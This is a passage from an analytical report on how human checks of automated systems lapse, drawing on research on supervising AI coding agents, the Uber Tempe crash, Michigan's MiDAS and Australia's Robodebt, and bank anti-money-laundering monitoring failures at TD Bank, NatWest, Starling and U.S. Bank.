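Mitchell and colleagues draw on other people's research and report no new experiment. Their claim about shortcuts has reasonable support, including from the programmers who relied on generic checks, but their claim that skill fades over time has less support. They cite a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were not overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone catches errors. They also cite developers who describe losing touch with their code, which is useful testimony but does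 not show how many more errors those developers now miss. They present the effect on training as a possibility and give no example of it happening.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) that provide better evidence on skill. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding it, reading code and finding bugs. This shows that beginners learn less when AI does the work, but not whether experts lose skills they already have.

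Some results suggest the opposite. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to AI agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did, and participants improved from the first round to the second. The study had only 36 participants and a single session, so it could easily have missed a slow decline. A proper test would measure how well developers find planted defects before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with developers who kept writing code themselves.

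Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The first point explains why supervising an agent is harder, but people can learn to do hard things. The second is stronger, because once a user has learned to spot one model's typical mistakes, the next model may make different ones.

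In this account, users remain responsible throughout. Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers leave nearly all the oversight to users without giving them the means to do it. If they are right, threatening users with blame would do little good, because users have too much to read and not enough practice. The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A person who can no longer follow the code has less to gain from opening it, and an employer who knows this may stop asking questions about the code.

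This may have gone furthest at AI companies. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The researchers also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. This ratio falls whenever output grows faster than reviewers' time, so the drop is evidence of workload at least as much as of complacency. Reviewers may also read code without commenting on it.

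Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. The loss of will is closer to the claim about responsibility than the loss of ability, which is what worries Mitchell and colleagues. Bodkin and colleagues want to require researchers to explain such work to independent auditors, and expect this to make the researchers check it more carefully. As evidence, they cite the 1996 summary by Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues, which grouped students and pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

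## Inquiries into failures where the human check was removed or nominal

Official inquiries cover months or years of real work, unlike most of the experiments, and investigators can demand recordings, emails and testimony that researchers rarely get. Inquiries are therefore good evidence of how a human check weakens inside an organization, but weaker evidence of why, because several possible causes usually change together.

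### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in detail.

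The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera facing her recorded her looking down towards it for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

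Uber relied heavily on its operators. It switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Its software also waited a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and did not brake hard at all if it was too late to avoid a collision. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and the factory system prevented the crash in 17 of them.

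Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other took notes on a laptop. The company then fitted a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. The operator in Tempe began working alone on October 25, less than five months before the crash.

The NTSB regards the second operator as an extra pair of eyes and as someone who reminds the driver of her responsibilities. People in the Berlin experiments checked less when they had a partner, which seems to conflict with this view, but a partition separated the partners. A second operator can see whether the driver is watching the road and would notice her phone, so the role is more like a supervisor's than a partner's. This view is plausible, though the NTSB gives no figures on phone use before and after the change.

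With the second operator gone, the camera was the main way to monitor operators. Uber said that managers reviewed recordings at random, but it could not document how often because it recorded only the reviews that found a violation. It acknowledged that reviews were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using a phone. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a recording of the Tempe operator, who had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

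When reviews follow complaints rather than being spot checks, operators can expect to escape them as long as nobody complains. Uber encouraged operators to report each other, but it had removed the person best placed to do so, the second operator in the passenger seat. Removing that operator and relying on complaints may therefore have done more damage together than either would have alone.

The supervisors' neglect of the recordings was also a failure of checking. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, and the company had no dedicated safety manager who might have asked them how many recordings they had watched. The state did not ask either. An order that Arizona's governor had issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to file a statement that they met certain requirements. Uber did not have to file one because it had an operator in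 the car, even though the operator was barely watching.

The reason the operator stopped watching is harder to establish. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and lack of training, and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, so boredom and the car's past reliability are both good explanations. However, she had decided at the start of the trip to put the phone where she could see it. Expecting to be questioned is more likely to change decisions like this than to change how well people concentrate.

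After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB wrote that these changes began to address the failures of oversight, but it published no figures on whether operators then watched the road more. Such figures would not have isolated the effect of the supervisor's attention, because Uber also retrained the operators and shortened their shifts.

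### Accusations of fraud in Michigan

The Tempe car had a person in it, but Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MiDAS without human backup from October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015, according to Government Technology. The system searched the records of employers and benefit claimants for discrepancies. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the system then sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that the claimant might have had no reason to open. Claimants had ten days to answer before the system sent a letter charging them with fraud. If they did not appeal within 30 days, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

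Investigators did handle some of the cases, which allows a rough comparison. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
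| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported that an earlier, smaller review of the automatic findings had put the error rate at 93%. In most of the cases reversed in the final review, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The software could compare two records but had no good way to tell fraud from a mistake, whereas an investigator could have telephoned the claimant and asked.

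A reversal rate of 44% is very poor for cases that a person had handled. One reason may be that the investigators were working from the same misleading figures as the computer. About halfway through reviewing these cases, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72% of the reversals involved quarterly wages that it had averaged. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging gives him $500 a week for the whole quarter, so he appears to have been working while he claimed benefits. An investigator who starts from the average will also see fraud unless he asks when the man was paid.

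The table cannot establish either that human involvement halved the error rate or that it achieved very little, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The cases it referred to them may have been stronger, or harder, than those it left to the computer.

The review also leaves out the false accusations that investigators stopped, because it covered only cases that ended in a penalty. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations were false when they reached the investigators, as in the automatic cases. If the investigators upheld all 15 true accusations and 12 of the false ones, they would have stopped 73 false accusations, yet 12 of their 27 penalties, or 44%, would later prove wrong. If only 44 of every 100 accusations were false and the investigators upheld all 100, 44% of the penalties would also prove wrong, but the investigators would have stopped no false accusations.

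We would need to know how many people the investigators cleared to tell these possibilities apart. But among the people they did not clear, more than four in ten penalties were not upheld on review, so the fact that an investigator had handled a case was weak evidence of guilt.

It took a long time for anyone to answer for this. The agency's director moved to "special projects" in January 2017, 17 months after the automatic decisions stopped. Her successor said she wanted to fix the problems and "not to place blame or take credit". The people accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

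### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia used the same kind of averaging, often over a full year, in a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. A Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on it in 2023.

The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the check that the scheme replaced. The Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records for years, and selected the files in which an overpayment looked most likely, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer then read each file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more precise pay records. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week and expected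 most cases to be resolved online without an officer.

The letters told people to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. It could do the same if they just confirmed the yearly total, which many did because the total was correct. Some people needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

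The scheme moved checking from an official to the person under suspicion. That person had the strongest reason to find a mistake, but often lacked the records or had never seen the letter. The department could demand records from employers, but it had little reason to do so. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, senior officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. A false debt that nobody challenged would have counted towards both.

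Complacency does not describe the compliance officers well, because at least some were willing to check the results and their managers had told them not to. In January 2017, a long-serving employee told a journalist that her colleagues had warned of false debts. According to a summary of her allegations, officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that people had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the allegations but also saw the need to introduce a manual check.

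The failure to ask questions was worse at higher levels. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services when the complaints began, testified that he had not considered whether the notices were lawful. The New Daily's *Minister at height of Robodebt scandal gives evidence* (2023) quotes him as saying that his mind was acting "as an implementer of the policy", and that he understood averaging had been in use for decades. A tax official told the inquiry that the tax office had taken no specific steps to make sure every use of its data was lawful under social security law.

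Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister in 2015, had a stronger case for not asking. Lawyers in his department had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom Holmes had referred, and its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The commission reasoned that ministers were "expected to rely" on their departments' advice, in a passage quoted at length in Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).

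Each of these positions is defensible by itself, since a government would get nothing done if everyone rechecked everything. They become dangerous when people rely on each other in a circle. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, asked whether the scheme was lawful. He accepted the social services department's assurance that it was, even though the inquiry considered the department's explanation unconvincing. Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report as independent proof that the scheme was lawful, although nobody had tested the legal question since the department gave its assurance.

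Deception also contributed, and making the Ombudsman more accountable would not necessarily have overcome it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled the social services department in 2015. Other officials may have kept quiet because they knew what their superiors wanted. Holmes found that the human services department's chief lawyer gave no advice about the legal risk because she knew executives did not want it, although the later investigation cleared her of corrupt conduct.

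These officials answered chiefly to ministers who wanted savings. This gave them a reason to agree, as with Tetlock's participants who knew their audience's politics. Even a tribunal with the power to cancel debts had little effect. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the inquiry counted 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected averaging. The department corrected individual cases but kept using the method.

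The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after its own lawyers first raised doubts. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion.

### Blame afterwards and questions beforehand

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can be blamed for something they could hardly control. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". It can happen without anyone planning it, because investigators and the public look for a person who could have prevented the harm, and the one at the controls is easier to identify than an engineer who chose a braking rule two years earlier.

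The Tempe operator fits this description in part. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. She had no say over the disabled brakes, the empty passenger seat, or software that did not account for pedestrians away from crossings. But she could have put the phone away, and she would then probably have prevented the crash. A clearer example would be an operator who was watching the road and had half a second's warning.

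In Michigan and Australia, the harm fell mainly on the people accused. Often no clerk was close enough to the decision to take the blame, and it was hard to establish who was responsible. Information Age's *Christian Porter takes responsibility for Robodebt* quotes Holmes's complaint that "everybody says it was really somebody else's doing". Porter, a former social services minister, was a partial exception, saying he wished he had asked more questions.

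Blame after a disaster comes too late to make the person more careful on the day, so only the expectation of blame could keep someone watchful. The Tempe operator had reason to be careful, in principle. Uber's rules made phone use grounds for dismissal, Arizona law forbade drivers to watch a screen, and a crash could have hurt her. But if she judged the risk by experience, she would have learned from months of uneventful driving that nothing happened when she looked down.

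If a supervisor had watched ten random minutes of each operator's driving every week, operators would have expected questions soon afterward about how well they had been monitoring the drive, whether or not there had been a crash. They would not have known which ten minutes the supervisor would choose. This is much closer to what Cymek's participants faced when they expected individual feedback, and this kind of accountability has some experimental support.

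Punishing people after a scandal can influence their successors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the head of the public service regulator be able to investigate former agency heads, and that the law allow disciplinary findings against them. Agency heads have more reason to ask questions while in office if they know that resigning will not protect them. But this deterrent depends on somebody discovering the failure. The commission also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which could question a scheme while it still appeared to be working.

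### Disasters as evidence

Investigators hold inquiries only when a test car fails to stop in time. If nine in ten companies neglected their recordings, about nine in ten fatal crashes would involve neglected recordings even if reviewing them made no difference. To show that neglect matters, an investigator would also need to know how often companies without crashes reviewed theirs. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether remote blame keeps people watchful. It did not keep the Tempe operator watching, but any operators it did keep watching would have had fewer crashes for the NTSB to investigate.

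Hindsight is a separate difficulty, because investigators know which moment mattered. The NTSB partly guarded against this by not assuming that an attentive driver would have seen the pedestrian when the software did, 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then coming out of a bend, and drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB also considered a later starting point, 3.9 seconds before impact. Inquiries into paperwork seldom have such a clear way to reconstruct what a careful person would have noticed. In the Robodebt case, the warning about averaging stands out now, but the budget package containing the scheme was one of 51 social services proposals that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015.

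Witnesses also know the outcome when they testify. A minister who tells an inquiry that he relied on his department may be describing what he thought at the time or giving the best defence he could find later. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people questioned about a position they have already taken concentrate on defending it. Testimony is therefore weak evidence that people felt entitled not to ask, much weaker than a document showing that they did not ask.

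Two careful inquiries can also reach different conclusions about the same person. In the 2023 report, Holmes faulted Morrison over what Cabinet was told, but the later investigation found that he had no reason to realize the proposal was misleading. The two inquiries addressed different questions, and the later one had new evidence that officers had long used averaging as a last resort. Someone who read only the 2023 report would be more confident about who should have asked questions than the evidence now supports.

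Uber may have had the data for a better test. Its cameras recorded operators both before and after the company removed the second person. If Uber kept the recordings, a researcher could have compared how long operators looked away from the road when they had a colleague beside them and when they were alone, including on the thousands of trips that ended safely.

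## Firms that rely on automated compliance alerts

Banks keep records of every payment, so they can go back over those that nobody examined and test what their automated monitoring misses. Regulators have required several banks to do this after a failure. The regulators' documents show how much suspicious activity got through, and they help distinguish cases in which people stopped checking from cases in which managers knew what they were missing and did not want to pay for more checks.

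### From payment to report

US and UK law requires banks to monitor for money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income) and to report suspicious activity. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) describes the usual sequence of steps.

A bank's monitoring software checks payments against rules called *scenarios*, such as "flag any account that receives more than a certain amount of cash in a week". Some programs also score how unusual each payment is for that customer. When a payment meets a rule or its score passes a threshold, the software raises a compliance alert. An analyst then looks at the account and either closes the alert or escalates it for investigation. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. In the United States,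 the report goes to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury.

People can stop looking at any of these steps, but some lapses are much easier to discover than others.

| Step | How checking can lapse | What a manager would see |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding in the data | Nobody confirms that the software receives every payment and reads it correctly | Nothing unusual, since a missing payment raises no alert |
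| Setting rules and thresholds | Nobody updates them, or managers set them to suit the number of staff | A steady, manageable number of alerts |
| Reviewing alerts | Analysts close alerts without examining the account | Alerts closed on time |
| Deciding whether to report | Investigators accept a convenient explanation | A file with a reason in it |
| Testing the system | The tester depends on the person being tested, or the tests stop | A signature, or no bad results |

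Centeno's lapse at Canaccord occurred at the third step, and the log recorded it. An error in the data can go unnoticed for longer because it leaves no unread alert behind.

### Ten thousand alerts

Suppose a bank's software raises 10,000 alerts a month, of which 95% are false and the other 500 deserve a report. If an analyst needs half an hour to review each alert, reviewing them all takes 5,000 hours. An analyst who can spend 120 hours a month on alerts will get through 240, so the bank needs about 42 analysts. They spend ten hours for every suspicious case they find.

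Now suppose the bank has only 30 analysts. They can review 7,200 alerts properly, which leaves 2,800. If those are typical, 140 suspicious cases go unread. The bank could tell the analysts to review all the alerts by spending under 22 minutes on each, but they might then miss cases they would otherwise have caught. It could also raise the threshold until the software produces only 7,200 alerts. The backlog would disappear, but nobody would have examined the 2,800 alerts that the higher threshold removed.

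Raising the threshold does less harm if the software ranks alerts well. If only 2% of the 2,800 lowest-scoring alerts are suspicious, the bank misses 56 cases instead of 140. The bank has to examine some of the alerts below the threshold to find out which figure is closer.

A false-alarm rate of 95% also gives analysts little reason to read alerts carefully. An analyst who closes every alert unread will be right 19 times out of 20, and more than a third of runs of 20 alerts will contain nothing suspicious. This can lead to *alert fatigue*, a loss of attention after many false alarms, even in analysts who remain fully accountable.

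Managers also have reason to economize because the bank pays for the ten hours it takes to find a suspicious case, while most of the harm from missing one falls on victims of crime. Unless a regulator is likely to discover the miss and make the bank pay for it, the bank is like the checker in the earlier illustration who bore only a small share of the harm.

### Payments and names that the software did not check

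TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, among other charges. From January 2018 to April 2024, its software did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank excluded most cheques and all domestic ACH payments (electronic transfers such as wage and bill payments) from monitoring. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023.

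TD Bank considered domestic ACH payments low risk, according to *$3B TD Bank AML Settlement Is A Wake-Up Call For All Banks* (2024), by the law firm Bradley. Bradley accepts that some domestic transfers can be fairly low risk but argues that newer services for paying other people have changed this. TD Bank introduced one such service, Zelle, without making sure that its monitoring software covered the service properly. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022.

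The executive in charge of US anti-money-laundering compliance was one of the people who most needed to know who was responsible for the software, but was unclear about it. The executive believed that problems with the technology were outside their supervision because the technology group reported to the bank's global head of anti-money-laundering. The global head did oversee the technology, so someone was responsible for it on paper.

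Both executives had to keep costs down under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant that budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), both at times listed developing the programme within this limit as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. TD Bank admits only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's account. If FinCEN is right, the executives were accountable for keeping spending low, which gave them a reason not to ask what the software was leaving out.

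At NatWest, a British bank, the software received a gold dealer's payments but misclassified some of them. The dealer, Fowler Oldfield, opened an account in 2011, with expected sales of £15 million a year and an understanding that the bank would handle no cash. It deposited about £365 million, including about £264 million in cash. The judge's sentencing remarks in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021) describe how the software treated cash paid in at the bank's cash centres as cheques. The rules for cheques were less strict, and the bank sometimes switched them off because they produced too many alerts. According to The Independent, the error lasted from 2008 to March 2017 and affected about £165 million of the dealer's payments.

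Even so, the software raised ten alerts about Fowler Oldfield between November 2013 and June 2016, and staff filed 11 internal reports. Employees had noticed large numbers of Scottish banknotes far from Scotland and a musty smell that suggested long storage. But NatWest reported nothing to the authorities about the company itself until the bank learned of a police investigation.

The investigators who closed these cases relied too heavily on explanations from the company's relationship manager, who had argued for taking it on as a customer. They did not ask for the company's risk rating. A data clean-up had wrongly changed the rating from high to low, and the manager had then raised it only to medium. Many of the investigators were inexperienced, and they prioritized closing alerts within 30 days. The software learned from past decisions, so each alert they closed, even on a weak explanation,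 made further alerts about similar activity less likely.

The investigators, like the nurses in the children's hospital, were making "primed" checks, and they deferred to a colleague even though the software had raised the alarm. The court fined NatWest £264.8 million, according to *NatWest fined £264.8 million for anti-money laundering failures* from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator.

UK banks must not deal with people on the government's sanctions list. From July 2017, the screening software at Starling, a British app-based bank, checked individual customers against only the people on the list who were UK citizens or residents. When the bank discovered the fault in January 2023, the software was checking against 39 of 3,088 names. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), at least one person on the list had opened an account.

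Starling's software had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers since July 1, 2022, but nobody noticed for seven months. With millions of customers, false matches alone should have produced some alerts. Starling did not track the number of alerts and had no formal method for testing the software. A test application in the name of a sanctioned person living abroad could have exposed the problem in 2017.

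Starling also had an early sign of the fault. In March 2021, the FCA told the bank that it was screening only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, and that the bank had given little reason for accepting the risk. Starling may have seen this as a policy question and not suspected an error in the settings, but nearly two years passed before it decided to correct the screening.

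Starling's second problem was more directly about responsibility. In September 2021, it agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. A consultancy found that senior managers disagreed about who was responsible for the restriction. The engineers who had to change the software did not know about the restriction.

### U.S. Bank and the test that it stopped

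U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, had measured what it was missing and so knew much more about it. Its parent company admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2018), in which prosecutors agreed to drop criminal charges after two years if the company complied.

In 2004, the bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace. One part scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, and another applied rules called queries. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the scoring part to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. That number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The bank also capped the number of alerts from the six queries that usually raised the most.

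If suspicious activity doubles, a fixed threshold based on risk produces roughly twice as many alerts, and managers can see that they need more staff. Under a cap, the number of alerts stays the same and the additional cases go unexamined. U.S. Bank had only 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period, and it acknowledged in its own documents as early as 2005 that staffing increasingly determined the limits.

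From at least 2007, the bank checked the effect of the caps through *below-threshold testing*, in which investigators examined a sample of cases that had scored slightly too low to raise an alert. If few had been suspicious, the bank could have been fairly confident that it was missing little. But in November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that between 30% and 80% of the cases sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, depending on the query. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives an average of 50%.

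At half an hour per case, a rate of 50% means one hour of work for each report, compared with ten hours in the example above. Lowering the thresholds would have been an unusually productive use of an investigator's time. The bank had tested only cases just below the thresholds used in four queries, and the rate would have dropped as it lowered them further. The result was still strong evidence that the thresholds were too high.

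The staff who set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. In December 2009, the officer who ran the anti-money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and asked to discuss hiring. He received no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually pass the threshold anyway, but fewer than half had done so in the small sample behind this claim. The bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it did not have the staff to investigate. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the OCC, the bank's regulator, could ask to see them.

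In June 2013, the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, possibly with some duplicates, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100. Another setting stopped queries from raising a new alert on an account for 90 days after the last one, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered staff to remove the cap on alerts from the scoring part, but in February 2013 they replaced it with thresholds chosen to produce about the same 500 alerts a month.

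The bank also had a nominal check on the software itself. The OCC had asked for an independent validation, but the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote one and asked a colleague to sign that he had read it, assuring the colleague that signing did not mean he was validating anything. A proper review by outside auditors would have cost at least tens of thousands of dollars. The manager told his colleague that "you are sufficient" until the regulator forced the bank to pay for one.

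The chief compliance officer hid the caps from people who might have objected. He removed references to them from a presentation for the chief executive and told newly hired officers that the OCC knew about the bank's practices and had at least tacitly approved them. In early 2014, a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the caps.

The bank later re-examined several six-month periods, including 1.7 billion transactions in customers' accounts. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, covering about $719 million. That is about nine reports per 100 alerts, so the example's 95% false-alarm rate is plausible, though one report can cover several alerts. The parent company agreed to pay $528 million, partly for failing to report a customer who ran an illegal lending business, and the bank paid another $70 million to FinCEN.

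This case complicates the claim that people check less when they no longer have to answer for the result. Staff at U.S. Bank hid the test results partly because they expected the regulator to ask questions. The prospect of accountability encouraged concealment because the bank controlled the evidence and, like some of Tetlock's participants, had already committed itself to a position. The examiner who knew where to look was more effective than the repeated earlier warnings.

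### Complacency, cost-cutting and concealment

These failures look alike from outside because in each, a bank failed to report suspicious customers or detect sanctioned ones. To tell complacency from cost-cutting, we need to know whether the people in charge were aware of what they were missing. Someone who wrongly assumes that a system works may be complacent, but someone who leaves the threshold alone to save money, after seeing that half of the cases below it are suspicious, is cutting costs.

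FinCEN concluded that both U.S. Bank and TD Bank acted "willfully", but in these civil cases the word also covers reckless disregard and wilful blindness, so the finding alone does not establish what either bank knew. The evidence of what U.S. Bank knew comes from its memos, minutes and test results.

| Bank | What the documents support best | What is less clear |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | Cost-cutting and concealment | Whether reviewers were careless with the alerts they did read |
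| TD Bank | Cost-cutting and confused responsibility | How far managers really believed that the unmonitored payments were safe |
| NatWest | Complacency among investigators, along with inexperience and time pressure | Whether fear of being questioned would have made them more sceptical |
| Starling | Untested software and confused responsibility | Whether managers understood how narrow the screening was |

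NatWest is the clearest example of complacency in the strict sense. Its parent group authorized spending £700 million on anti-money-laundering systems between 2010 and 2015, and Cockerill accepted that the bank was trying to comply. The investigators had alerts and reports but did not challenge a colleague's explanations, a problem that more spending on software would not have solved.

Starling's case best fits the claim about responsibility, because when people disagree about whose job something is, each may expect someone else to be questioned about it. But the bank's managers also lacked experience, and its customer base had grown from about 43,000 in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. It is unclear from the FCA's account how much of the failure would have been prevented if one manager had clearly been in charge.

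None of the documents measures alert fatigue. NatWest switched off rules that produced too many alerts, but it did so because of workload, which does not show that anyone's attention had declined. To detect fatigue, a bank would need to plant similar suspicious cases early and late in an analyst's shift and compare how many the analyst caught. Fatigue cannot explain why nobody noticed that Starling had gone seven months without alerts.

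### What people could not have done by hand

All four banks would have had far worse coverage without software. Spending one second on each of the 1.7 billion transactions that U.S. Bank re-examined would have taken one person more than 230 years of full-time work. When the U.S. Department of Justice charged TD Bank's parent company, it called effective automated monitoring necessary for institutions of its size and objected to how little the bank monitored automatically.

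Starling's recovery also shows how much automation can do. Once the bank had corrected the settings, it rescreened 3.5 million customers in two weeks, producing about 48,000 alerts. It also introduced automated daily checks on its promise not to open high-risk accounts, and breaches dropped sharply, although the bank had also improved staffing and supervision. The work after screening took longer. When Starling reviewed nearly four million past payments, the software raised an alert for one in five, and the whole review took 16 months.

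Software is also more consistent than people. Staff at some NatWest branches reported Fowler Oldfield's cash, but others did not, including some at branches and centres that took in between £12 million and £43 million. TD Bank employees accepted more than $57,000 in gift cards from one money launderer, and five employees helped another laundering network. Bribing an employee does not stop a rule from flagging every large deposit, unless that employee has the access to change it.

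However, software that applies the same rule every time also repeats its errors. NatWest's software treated cash as cheques for more than eight years, whereas a cashier who made that mistake would soon have noticed. The software also had no access to some of the most useful evidence, such as the smell of the notes. The 11 staff reports and ten automated alerts do not show which method detects more, because the software was faulty and staff saw only part of the account.

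Firms that sell automated checks promise much more. Kotur (2025), whose company sells AI for compliance checks, argues in *Will AI-Powered Checks Spell the End of ‘Compliance Theater?’* that checking every case will soon be cheaper than checking a sample. He reports that reviewing a mortgage file used to take two or three hours and now takes 12 minutes, including eight minutes of human review. That would save a lot of time, but he gives no figures on how many errors either method catches. If the human reviewer mostly confirms what the software found, this is another primed check.

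Firms that check every case by machine also still need people to review samples. U.S. Bank's software scored transactions across its accounts, but the bank learned what it was missing only when people examined cases the software had not flagged.

### Software that closes alerts

AI can now also do the analyst's work of examining alerts and closing them. Suppose such a system handles the 10,000 alerts in the example, closing 90% of the 9,500 false ones and wrongly closing 4% of the 500 suspicious ones. Analysts then receive 1,430 alerts, of which about a third are suspicious. Six analysts can do the work of 42, and they find suspicious activity often enough to have a reason to read carefully. The bank misses 20 suspicious cases because of the software, compared with the 140 it would have missed by leaving 2,800 alerts unread.

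Now suppose that criminals change their methods and the software wrongly closes 200 suspicious alerts, or 40% of the total suspicious ones. Analysts receive 1,250 alerts, of which about a quarter are still suspicious. They are less busy than before and their work looks just as worthwhile, so they have little reason to suspect a problem.

| Software wrongly closes | Alerts sent to analysts | Suspicious share of those | Suspicious cases missed | Suspicious share of closed alerts |
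|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of suspicious alerts | 1,430 | 34% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 40% of suspicious alerts | 1,250 | 24% | 200 | 2.3% |

The difference is clearest among the closed alerts. A person who examined 400 of them at random would expect to find about one suspicious case in the first situation and nine in the second. This check uses the same idea as below-threshold testing, and a bank can neglect either one because the work is dull when the software is good and evidence of bad software is unwelcome.

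US and UK authorities have so far criticized poor control of automation more than automation itself. The OCC, for example, faulted Community Federal Savings Bank for alerts that its software wrongly closed. The FCA criticized Starling's lack of testing and of figures on alerts, and credited the bank for later having outsiders test its screening. Kotur adds that the FCA itself uses AI, for instance to look for unauthorized firms. A bank that lets software close alerts therefore needs evidence that the closures are right.

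Frank, Gibson and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *‘Blame the Bot’ Won’t Cut It in Front of Regulators*. They are consultants who advise firms under investigation, so they have an interest in the subject, but their advice fits the enforcement cases. They write that regulators judge a firm's decisions and the evidence behind them, and that a firm should know who is accountable when a tool clears an issue. A firm could satisfy this by putting a name beside each automatic closure, but if that person never examines any closures, they are only another approver in name.

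### Automated compliance certificates

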